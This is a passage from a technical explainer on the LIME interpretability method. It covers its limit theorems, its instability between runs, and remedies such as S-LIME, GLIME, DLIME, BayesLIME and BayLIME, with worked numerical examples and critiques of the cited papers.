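| terrible | −1.00 | −1.08 | −1.25 | −1.46 | −1.36 |
| sound | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0 |
| battery | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0 |

The third column shows how much the score changes when a word is added back to a review missing only that word. LIME exaggerates this effect for both informative words, and does so more with a wide kernel, which gives more weight to very short copies. It still gets the order and signs right, and the 1.36 rule is fairly close even though a four-word review is not a long document.

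"Sound" has zero weight in the black box, but LIME gives it a small positive coefficient because deleting it raises the TF-IDF values of "great" and "terrible", which lowers the score from −0.50 to −0.58.

The same scaling makes coefficients hard to compare between documents. In a text of 100 equally rare words, every TF-IDF value is 0.1, so a word with a weight of 1 gets a coefficient of about 0.14. In the four-word review it would get about 0.7. A reader comparing the two explanations might conclude that the black box gives the word a different weight in each text, when only the length of the text has changed.

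### Trees that test for words

Mardaoui and Garreau could calculate the coefficients exactly, at any kernel width, for small decision trees that check whether certain words are present. Their example returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula, the tree is

food + about × everything − food × about × everything,

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Limit explanations add up here as they do for tables, so it is enough to know the coefficients for each product. In a long document with a wide kernel, a product of p words gives each of them 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two and 0.3 for three. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. LIME gives the largest coefficient to the word at the root of the tree, which can settle the prediction alone.

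They checked the theory on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. Over 100 runs with 5,000 samples and the default width, LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted values, and the coefficients for words that the tree did not use were close to zero.

But they could not prove that LIME gives words the black box ignores a coefficient of exactly zero, as it does with unused columns in a table, and their formula shows that it doesn't. If a black box returns 1 only when two particular words are both present, then with a wide kernel every other word in a text of d words gets −1/(d(d − 1)). That is −0.08 in a four-word review and −0.001 in a 30-word one, so the flaw matters only for very short texts such as headlines or search queries.

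### What hiding patches measures

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived a formula of the same form with different constants. The weights are the same function of the share of components removed, but the program tosses a fair coin for each superpixel instead of first choosing how many to remove. One patch's presence therefore reveals nothing about the others. As the kernel widens, the sum over the other patches drops out and the coefficient approaches

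βⱼ = 2 · (average score of copies with patch j − average score of all copies).

Half of all copies contain the patch, so this equals the average score with the patch minus the average score without it. A patch that has no effect on the black box's score gets exactly zero in this case.

The package's default width comes close to this limit. In a picture with 60 superpixels, copies that contain a given superpixel make up 50% of the samples and about 51% of the total weight.

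Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that LIME produces it when all masks are weighted equally. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found numerically that, at LIME's default kernel widths, changes in the black box's outputs could alter LIME's coefficients about as much as they could alter Banzhaf values.

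### Shape detectors

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what this average means for a simple shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the detector returns 1 for the original picture and LIME replaces removed superpixels with black. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel, even if one contains only one pixel of the shape. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this pattern on handwritten digits with 1,000 samples per run.

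The coefficients shrink quickly as the shape crosses more patches. If it crosses five, each patch gets a coefficient of 1/16, or about 0.06, even though painting over any one of them in the original picture would lower the score from 1 to 0. The coefficient is small because LIME mostly tests half-erased pictures, and the other four patches are all present in only one copy out of 16. A reader would be wrong to conclude from 0.06 that a patch hardly matters in the original picture.

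Removing fewer patches at a time would bring the number closer to the effect on the original image. The weighted Banzhaf value does this by keeping each of the other patches with a chosen probability instead of one half. If that probability is 0.9, each of the five patches gets 0.9⁴, or 0.66. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) derives a formula for computing weighted Banzhaf values for decision trees, including values for groups of features that act together. The formula depends on the tree's structure, so it can't be applied to a black box, but anyone could change the probability with which LIME's image sampler keeps each patch.

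Text is less prone to this problem because LIME's text sampler produces more copies with only a few words removed. If a black box's output depends on five words all being present, LIME gives each word a weight of about 0.14 in a long document.

### A linear model on two patches

The result for linear models is exact at every kernel width. If the black box multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight λ and adds up the results, a superpixel's coefficient is

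βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (original brightness of pixel u − fill brightness of pixel u),

where the sum runs over the pixels u in the patch. The surrogate's constant is the score of a picture made entirely of fill, so the constant and the coefficients add up to the original score. In the limit of many samples, LIME has no anchoring gap for such a model.

Consider a picture with four pixels and two superpixels. Patch A has brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.7, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Patch B is darker, with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.4 and weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The black box gives the picture a score of 0.60. If LIME fills missing patches with a grey of brightness 0.5, the coefficients are

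- A: 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = +0.20,
- B: 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.10.

An all-grey picture scores 0.50, and 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.10 gives back 0.60. The next table repeats the calculation for two other fills.

| Fill | Constant | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (0.5) | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Black (0) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Each patch's mean | 0.60 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

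Patch B's coefficient is negative when LIME fills hidden patches with grey and positive when it fills them with black. Both signs are correct, since B is darker than the grey and brighter than black, so an explanation of an image is incomplete unless it states the fill. By default, the package fills each patch with its own mean colour, which brings both coefficients close to zero. If the black box gave every pixel in a patch the same weight, that patch's coefficient would be exactly zero with this fill, however large the weight.

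### Why the coefficients resemble integrated gradients

The linear formula also suggests what LIME measures on a black box that is smooth but not linear. Hiding a patch moves its pixels from their original values to the fill. If the score changes smoothly, its change is roughly the sum, over those pixels, of the distance each pixel moves times the average slope of the score along the way.

Integrated gradients, another explanation method, computes nearly the same product. It multiplies a pixel's difference from a baseline image by the black box's average gradient for that pixel along a straight path between the two images. Garreau and Mardaoui took the fill image as the baseline and replaced the black box with a linear model whose weights are these average gradients. By their theorem, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is then the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. They averaged over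 the path because the gradient at the original picture alone can be close to zero when a network is very confident.

To see how well the approximation works for real networks, they compared the superpixels with the highest coefficients under the two methods, using 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from the 2017 ImageNet challenge. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, while the ImageNet ones are larger and more realistic. The scores below are Jaccard indices, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

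| Network | Pictures | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Two random lists of five out of 60 superpixels would score about 0.05. A score of 0.43 means the two lists share three of their five superpixels. The methods therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but not enough for one to replace the other on a large network. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise in LIME, which used only 1,000 copies of each picture.

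The sizes of the coefficients agreed less well than the rankings. To see why, suppose the score is the product of three pixels' brightnesses, each pixel is its own patch with a brightness of 1, and the fill is black. Each pixel's integrated gradient is 1/3 because the path brightens all three together. LIME's wide-kernel coefficient is 1/4 because LIME switches the pixels on and off separately.

LIME's resemblance to integrated gradients disappears if the black box's output changes in jumps. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are all zero, while LIME can still detect the jumps. For a smooth network whose gradients are available, integrated gradients require much less computation. These experiments used 20 gradient evaluations per picture, compared with 1,000 queries for LIME.

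### How far the theorems reach

The limit formulas hold for any black box with bounded outputs, but they contain averages over all possible masks. Nobody can work out these averages by hand for a deep network, so the formulas show what LIME averages but not what the result will be.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the text theorem to a small non-linear network with one layer of attention, a mechanism central to modern language models. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, called its value, and averages the values using weights called attention. A final layer converts the average into a score. When LIME replaces missing words with a placeholder, a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to the word's contribution to the score minus the placeholder's contribution in the same position.

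Attention weights, which people often read as explanations, are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a prediction. They also leave out the final layer, which may cancel the effect of a word that received a lot of attention. LIME's coefficients can be negative, and they reflect the final layer. However, a word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a coefficient near zero, so the choice of placeholder matters, as the choice of fill does for images. The theorem assumes a long document with no repeated words, though Lopardo and colleagues found that its predictions also matched LIME well on a review with repetitions. They warn that the approximation errors could build up in networks with several layers.

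None of these theorems covers feature selection, which changes the coefficients of the words that remain. With a wide kernel, limiting LIME to one word of the four-word review changes the coefficient of "terrible" from −1.46 to −1.36. The image explainer keeps every superpixel by default, so leaving out feature selection matters less for images.

The theorems are also little help in choosing the number of samples. At the default width, the number that guarantees an accurate text explanation includes a factor of e^160, which is more than 10⁶⁹. In practice, 5,000 samples were enough for LIME's typical output to match Mardaoui and Garreau's predictions on documents with up to 52 distinct words. With only 50 samples, the coefficients varied greatly from run to run.

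## Why do two runs give different explanations, and what fixes that?

Each run of LIME draws new perturbed samples, so two runs on the same input rarely return exactly the same coefficients. With more samples, the coefficients approach the limit explanation and the differences between runs shrink. At the sample sizes people use, these differences can still change which components the explanation lists and in what order.

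Researchers use the word "instability" for several problems. Knab and colleagues put small changes in the input, sampling, repeated runs and changes in the black box under one heading. Suppose that a bank uses LIME to explain why its model refused a loan. The explanation could change for at least three reasons:

- The bank runs LIME again on the same application with the same settings, and the program draws different samples.
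- The applicant turns 46, which moves her into another age bin.
- An analyst changes the kernel width or the number of bins.

More samples help only in the first case. The jump at a bin boundary and the effect of the settings are part of the limit explanation, so they remain however many samples the bank draws. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) calls a method stable if it gives the same explanation for the same input and model, and consistent if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs and across retrained versions of a model. The rest of this section is about stability in that sense.

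### How sampling noise reaches the coefficients

With a wide kernel, an image patch's coefficient is roughly the difference between the average scores of copies with and without the patch. Both averages come from a limited number of copies, so both contain some error. With *n* equally weighted copies, the coefficient's standard error, which is the typical size of its error, is about

2s/√n.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps between the black box's scores and those of the best linear surrogate. If the black box is exactly additive, as it was for the two-word review, *s* is zero, and any set of copies large enough to determine the coefficients gives the same answer. The noise is therefore worst where the surrogate fits badly. With tabular data, un-binning adds more noise. Sokol and Flach note that some algorithms for dividing images into patches also use random numbers, so the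 patches can differ between runs.

Suppose *s* is 0.2 and two patches have coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 in the limit. The next table shows how often a run would put them in the wrong order.

| Copies | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 16,000 | 0.003 | 1% |

Halving the error takes four times as many copies. A patch with a coefficient of 0.30 would stay well ahead of both in every row, so instability mostly affects the middle and bottom of the list.

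### Near-ties in the selection

Feature selection magnifies these small errors because a component is either included or left out. K-LASSO adds components one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with the part of the scores that the surrogate has not yet explained. When two components are almost equally correlated with it, which one gets picked is a matter of chance.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) demonstrates this instability with the black box f = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent columns. The selection step should add the columns in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, but with 1,000 samples it added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. Ordinary least squares on all three columns would recover the coefficients exactly from any run's samples, so the selection step causes all of the instability here. An explanation limited to two columns would include x₃ and omit x₂ in about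 one run in five.

They then tried real data on breast tumours, with 30 features per case. The black box was a random forest of 500 trees that classified tumours as benign or malignant with about 95% accuracy. They explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied.

The type of black box also affects how much the runs agree. When Zhou and colleagues explained a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, on the same data, the average Jaccard index between lists of five features was 0.18, compared with 0.59 for the forest. Two random lists of five out of 30 features would score about 0.10, so the runs for the support vector machine agreed on little.

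### Image maps that change with the seed

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that LIME's image maps also change between runs. They used LIME to explain four classifiers' predictions for 1,735 photographs, dividing each photograph into 50 superpixels. The map from one random seed (the number that determines a program's random draws) differed from the maps from four other seeds, and maps made with 500 samples differed from those made with 1,000. One of their three similarity measures stayed high, but it responds to outlines, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the superpixels' fixed outlines kept it high.

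Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small malicious changes to pixels. This training did not make LIME more stable on all three measures, perhaps because LIME changes whole patches rather than single pixels.

Bansal and colleagues scored explanations by insertion, which restores the most important parts of a picture first. The score varied 130.5 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed. That ratio doesn't show how much the score varies for a single picture, because they averaged the scores over all 1,735 pictures before measuring the variation. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, whereas a new number of superpixels can shift the scores of many pictures in the same direction. A developer who looks only at average scores could conclude that the seed hardly matters, even though individual users get different maps.

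### Two ways to measure stability

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes running LIME several times on the same input and computing two indices, each from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same components. It is the number of components two runs share divided by the number each run lists, averaged over all pairs of runs.

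The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a component gets similar coefficients in different runs. Each coefficient has a 95% confidence interval, and each component's score is the share of pairs of runs in which its intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these scores over the components.

Suppose that three runs on one loan application each list three components.

| Component | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
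|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | +0.31 | +0.29 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Age | +0.06 | not listed | +0.05 |
| Years in job | not listed | +0.05 | not listed |

Runs 1 and 3 share all three components, and the other two pairs share two of the three. The VSI is the average of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, or about 78%.

For the CSI, suppose that each interval extends 0.03 on either side of the coefficient. The income intervals overlap in all three pairs of runs. The debt intervals overlap in two of the three pairs, but not in runs 1 and 2, where they are −0.23 to −0.17 and −0.15 to −0.09. The age intervals overlap in the only pair that has them. "Years in job" appears in only one run, so there is no pair to compare and it is left out. The CSI is the average of 1, 2/3 and 1, or 89%.

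Both indices need a benchmark. If LIME chose seven features out of 20 at random, the VSI would still average 35. The CSI has a more serious weakness, because noisy coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily. If two runs estimate the same value and their intervals are correct, the intervals fail to overlap only about once in 180 pairs, however noisy the runs are. A coefficient of +0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next counts as agreement if each interval extends 0.1 either way, although the applicant would read the two results as opposites. The range of the coefficients is therefore worth checking as well as the index.

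Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a model that used 20 features to predict which borrowers would fail to repay, trained on data from Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on one customer, listing seven features each time. Both indices were high with a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, but low with a poor choice of these settings, which produced a different explanation on every run.

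Doing ten runs and computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so the check is fast enough to use on a single contested decision. The user can also average the coefficients from the ten runs, which is about as accurate as one run with ten times the samples if every run fits the same components and the ridge penalty is negligible.

### How many samples are enough?

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but the user doesn't know in advance how many a given input needs. The team that explained pathology reports chose 50,000 samples only after rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports.

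S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, chooses the number during the run. It starts with a batch of, say, 1,000 copies. Each time the lasso is about to admit a component, the program compares the two leading candidates and tests whether the same one would probably win with a new batch. The test requires

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2v/n).

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ measure how closely the two candidates follow the unexplained part of the scores, and *v* is the variance of the difference between them for a single copy. Z sets the confidence level and is 1.64 for 95%. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling noise in both the current batch and the imagined new one.

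If the lead is large enough, the program adds the component and moves to the next step. If not, it calculates how many copies would make a lead of that size convincing, draws them, and starts the selection again. If the lead is half the size the test requires, the program needs four times as many copies. Two components with exactly equal effects would never pass, so the user sets a maximum number of copies. Once the program reaches that maximum, it makes its final selection without testing.

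Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on one breast-cancer prediction, with 1,000 samples for LIME and up to 10,000 for S-LIME. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

| Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| First two | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First three | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 |

LIME always chose the same two features for the top two places, but their order varied. If 15 of 20 runs put one feature first and five put the other first, the score is 0.61. S-LIME was less stable than its score of 0.85 suggests. Zhou and colleagues saw only two different explanations from it, which differed in the fifth feature, so a score of 0.85 means that 14 runs gave one explanation and six gave the other. They attribute the disagreement to a near-tie between the two features and expect a higher maximum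 to reduce it. A reader might learn more from being told that the two features are nearly tied.

Over 50 breast-cancer cases, the index for five features rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. The gain was much larger on a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. That model uses 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME has 600 features to choose from. Over 50 patients, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.99, using up to 100,000 samples.

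LIME had only 1,000 samples in these comparisons, a fifth of the package's default. Zhou and colleagues did not report results for LIME with 10,000 or 100,000 samples, so the gains show mainly that more samples help. The test should use fewer queries on easy inputs, where it can stop early. Hard inputs can take prohibitively long. If the black box takes a tenth of a second per query, 100,000 queries take almost three hours. The test also checks only the order in which components enter, so it does not guarantee accurate coefficients.

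Other methods reduce the noise without drawing as many samples. OptiLIME can widen the kernel, and BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, uses prior knowledge about the coefficients. Using fewer, larger components may also help, as the coarse grid did on scanned pages.

### Are tiny weights to blame?

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes LIME's instability to the weights of the samples. In the paper's account, a copy of the image with *m* superpixels removed gets the weight exp(−m/σ²), where the kernel width σ is 0.25 by default. Removing one superpixel therefore reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth, and removing 10 of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data, so the coefficients shrink towards zero, and their order depends on which slightly heavier copies the program happened to draw.

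They tested this on 100 photographs with ten seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was still only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples. Giving every copy the same weight made LIME more stable. Removing the penalty helped only a little, so the weights seem to cause more of the instability than the penalty does.

Tan and colleagues' diagnosis depends on the distance measure. With the LIME package's cosine distance, the copy that has lost half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50 instead. The weights of a thousand copies then add up to several hundred, so a penalty of 1 makes little difference. The diagnosis therefore does not fit the package's default image settings, but it describes what happens with tabular data when a user makes the kernel too narrow.

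Their remedy is to draw close copies more often instead of giving distant copies less weight. In their formula, each missing superpixel multiplies the weight by exp(−1/σ²). The program can get the same effect by keeping each superpixel independently with probability

1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and weighting all copies equally. This version, GLIME-Binomial, has the same limit explanation as LIME with their weights, provided the user rescales the penalty to match. It spends no queries on copies that barely count. With σ = 1, each copy keeps about 73% of its superpixels.

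Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples at a kernel width of 0.25. But at that width, their formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. In 400 copies of a picture with 20 superpixels, the chance that even one superpixel is missing is about one in a thousand. The surrogate would be fitted to 400 identical pictures, so every run would agree, but none would contain any information about the superpixels. Either the experiment used a different formula or the agreement at this width is meaningless. This problem does not arise at larger widths such as σ = 1, where GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer samples than LIME.

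The paper's claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME rests partly on two theorems, which give the number of samples that guarantees an accurate explanation for each method. LIME's number includes a factor of 2^(8d), where *d* is the number of superpixels, and GLIME-Binomial's does not. These numbers are only sufficient, however, so LIME may need far fewer samples. GLIME-Binomial's number is also impractically large at a kernel width of 0.25, where it includes a factor of e⁶⁴, or more than 10²⁷.

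Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of hiding patches, so it needs no fill colour. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples. Like C-LIME, it measures smoothed slopes rather than the effect of removing a patch.

### Repeatable explanations can still be wrong

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time. Sokol and Flach list this and deterministic sampling as ways to control the randomness. A fixed seed lets an auditor, for example, reproduce the exact explanation that a bank sent to a customer.

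Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeat one of the possible results, but it doesn't remove the sampling error. In the breast-cancer example, the seed would determine which of two features ranked first. A bank could try seeds until it found an explanation it liked. It is safer to run LIME with several seeds and check that the results agree before fixing and recording one.

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, removes the random draws. It groups similar rows of the training data by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster that the input's nearest neighbours belong to, and fits the linear surrogate to the black box's outputs for the rows in that cluster. The same input always leads to the same cluster, so repeated runs give the same explanation. Comparing repeated runs therefore can't show whether DLIME's explanation is any good.

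DLIME needs few queries because the black box only has to score existing rows, but the user needs the training data. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the black box badly in regions with few training points. If a bank has hardly any customers over 80, the cluster for an 85-year-old may consist mostly of people in their seventies, and the surrogate then describes the model's behaviour for those younger customers. A cluster of 12 rows could not determine 20 coefficients. Chance still affects the explanation, because a different sample of customers would have produced different clusters.

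Visani and colleagues make the same point about their own indices, which can show that LIME's explanations agree on every call even when they are far from the model. A test by Zhou and colleagues shows how easy this is to overlook. They used a formula as the black box so that they would know the right answer, and S-LIME listed the same features in all 20 runs, but they reported only how well the runs agreed, not whether the order was correct. They also seem to have the expected order wrong, because they put x₁ before x₂. The two enter the formula through 10·sin(πx₁x₂), and at the chosen point (x₁ = 0.51, x₂ = 0.49) the slope is 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂.

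## Can a local surrogate say how uncertain it is?

LIME reports each coefficient as a single number. Running it ten times shows how much that number varies, but takes ten times as many queries. A Bayesian surrogate estimates the variation from one run and gives each coefficient a range, such as +0.10 to +0.48.

Bayesian regression uses a probability distribution to describe what the analyst knows about a coefficient. The prior is the distribution before any samples arrive, and updating it with the samples gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior's probability.

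Suppose that the prior for an image patch's coefficient is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The perturbed samples then give an estimate of +0.30 with a standard error of 0.10. The posterior mean is an average of the two, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance. The prior therefore gets a weight of 1/0.5² = 4 and the new estimate a weight of 1/0.1² = 100:

(4 × 0 + 100 × 0.30)/104 = +0.29.

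The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√104, or about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from +0.10 to +0.48. With a hundred times as many samples, the estimate's weight would be 10,000 and the prior would hardly matter.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in BayesLIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, applied this idea to LIME and KernelSHAP and named the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Their model of the black box's output is

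f(z) = b·z′ + e,

where b is the list of coefficients, z′ is the mask and e is the surrogate's error on that sample. The error has mean zero and variance τ²/πₓ(z), so the model expects small errors on samples with large weights and tolerates larger ones elsewhere. The prior for each coefficient is a bell curve with mean zero and variance τ². The program estimates τ² from the samples, starting from a prior so weak that it has almost no influence.

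With Z for the masks, W for the weights and y for the black box's outputs, as before, the posterior for the coefficients has

mean b̂ = V ZᵀWy and variance τ²V, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹.

BayesLIME keeps LIME's coefficients and adds an interval around each one. Its posterior mean is exactly what ridge regression returns with a penalty of 1, the LIME package's default, so that default already amounts to a prior that favours coefficients near zero.

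Slack and colleagues illustrate the benefit of intervals with a prediction about a defendant in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. With 100 samples, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 samples, the defendant's sex clearly was. LIME's bar chart for the 100-sample run would have shown a ranking without indicating that it was mostly noise.

The error term e has its own posterior, which measures how badly the surrogate fits. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows without limit, the uncertainty about the coefficients falls to zero, while the uncertainty about the error converges to the bias of the linear fit, which is the mismatch that remains even with the best possible coefficients.

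For example, a black box might return 1 if two patches are both present and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of present and absent patches are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate with an intercept gives each patch a coefficient of +0.50, and its prediction is off by 0.25 for every combination.

| Samples | Typical 95% interval for each patch | Typical error of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
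| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.25 |

The proposition calls the limiting coefficients the "true feature importance scores", but "true" here means only that they are the limit explanation. A reader who saw only the last interval might wrongly think the explanation is almost perfect.

Slack and colleagues summarize the error term with one score, the height of its posterior curve at zero. A higher score means a better fit. They describe it as the probability density that the surrogate matches the black box perfectly. It is easy to mistake for a probability, but it can exceed 1, and is about 1.6 in the two-patch example. The score is useful for comparing explanations of the same prediction, but it has no natural threshold for a good explanation.

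### How many more samples?

The interval also lets a user estimate the cost of a more exact answer. The program draws a small first batch of S samples and measures two quantities: the average weight w̄, and q, the average of each squared error multiplied by its weight. For a 95% interval of width r, the number of additional samples is

G = 4q / [w̄ · (r/1.96)²] − S.

Suppose 200 samples have an average weight of 0.5 and the surrogate is typically off by 0.2, so q is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. For r = 0.04, the formula gives 384 − 200 = 184 more samples. For r = 0.02, it gives 1,537 − 200 = 1,337 more.

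The derivation sets the "width" r equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the middle of the interval to one end. With 384 samples, the interval in this example would extend 0.04 on each side, for a total width of 0.08. A total width of 0.04 requires setting r to 0.02. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the widths obtained were close to those requested, so the experiments may have measured half-widths too.

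In those tests, the number of samples needed for pictures of the same digit ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the least demanding width, and from 200 to 20,000 at more demanding ones. A fixed default will therefore waste queries on some inputs and leave the explanations of others too noisy. The formula assumes that each component is present in half of the samples, as with LIME's image masks, so it does not apply directly to the package's text sampler or to binned tables.

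### Are the intervals the right size?

Well-calibrated 95% intervals contain their target value about 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 samples and checked whether they contained the coefficients from a run with 10,000 samples. They used two tabular datasets, four classes of photographs and seven handwritten digits. BayesLIME's intervals contained those coefficients between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%.

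That is a good result, but it shows only that a short run can predict the outcome of a much longer run of the same procedure. It also depends on using a weak prior for the error. A prior that favored tiny errors and carried as much weight as 100 samples made the intervals too narrow, and only 72.2% of them contained the longer run's value. Priors that favored large errors made the intervals so wide that they always contained it.

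The paper's user study is weaker evidence. Its 31 participants tried to recognise handwritten digits after the researchers hid the parts that an explanation ranked most important. They got 30.7% wrong with BayesLIME's explanations and 25.7% wrong with LIME's, which suggests that the parts BayesLIME ranked highest were more informative. The reported standard error of 0.003 and p-value of 0.028 are inconsistent, since a five-point difference with standard errors that small would give a far lower p-value.

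The study also didn't test whether intervals help people, because it didn't show them to anyone. For each image, the researchers generated explanations with roughly three to 3,000 samples. They then picked the LIME explanation by how well the surrogate fitted and the BayesLIME explanation by the height of the error curve at zero. With three samples and 20 patches, a surrogate can fit nearly every sample and still be useless, so choosing by fit may have favoured some of LIME's worst explanations.

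### Starting from earlier knowledge

BayesLIME's prior contains no information about particular components. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use one that does. The prior might come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from a tool that tests the model for faults. In the simplest case, with one numerical column in standard units and equal weights, the posterior mean is

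λ/(λ + αwn) · μ₀ + αwn/(λ + αwn) · b̂.

Here μ₀ is the coefficient expected beforehand and b̂ is the estimate from n new samples, each with weight w. The constant α is one divided by the variance of the surrogate's errors, and λ sets how much influence the prior has. Zhao and colleagues interpret λ as the number of earlier data points the prior is based on.

The next table applies the formula to two LIME runs that gave different estimates, +0.31 and +0.17. The prior is +0.10, and each run has 100 samples with w = 0.5 and α = 1.

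| λ | Share of the prior | First run | Second run | Gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.31 | +0.17 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 29% | +0.25 | +0.15 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 80% | +0.14 | +0.11 | 0.03 |

The prior is the same in every run, so the more weight it has, the more the runs agree. Its weight depends on α as well as λ. A value of α = 1 means the surrogate is typically off by one unit. If the black box returns probabilities and the surrogate is typically off by 0.2, α is 25, and a prior with λ = 20 has less than 2% of the weight.

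Zhao and colleagues tested stability on house-price data by explaining the same prediction 200 times and computing Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between the feature rankings to 1 for identical rankings. LIME's score was low with fewer than 200 samples and rose with more samples. BayLIME without an informative prior was indistinguishable from LIME, so any improvement comes from the prior. Informative priors raised agreement more when the ratio λ/α was 200 than when it was 20.

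In one of these tests, agreement first fell as the number of samples grew and then recovered. With hardly any samples, every run returned the prior, so the runs agreed, but their explanations contained no information about the black box. More samples added noise, and agreement improved again only once there were enough to average it out. The prior also made explanations less sensitive to the kernel width, because μ₀ does not depend on it.

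Zhao and colleagues tested whether an informative prior can make explanations more accurate, using two traffic-sign classifiers with backdoors. A backdoor is a small pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to, so the right explanation is known. They took their prior from Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such patterns. They then measured how much the explanations overlapped with the real pattern on 500 pictures, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

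| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse alone | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| TrojanAttack | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The gains are small but interesting, because the prior for BadNet missed the pattern completely. It was close enough to help after the researchers spread its importance over the surrounding pixels. They also took priors from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal gradients and so is not available to someone who can only query the model. On ordinary photographs with about 100 to 400 samples, the combination scored better on insertion and deletion than LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM alone.

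### What if the prior is wrong?

A bad prior, however, makes the explanation "consistently and robustly bad", in the words of Zhao and colleagues. If the limit coefficient is +0.24, the strongest prior brings the two runs above closest together but leaves both further from that value than they were without a prior.

Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, because the black box's true behaviour is unknown. They regard a prior as evidence and think it unwise to discard it without a sound reason. If there is proof that it can't be trusted, the user should leave it out. They add that every Bayesian method depends on its priors, and that obtaining them from trustworthy sources is a separate engineering problem.

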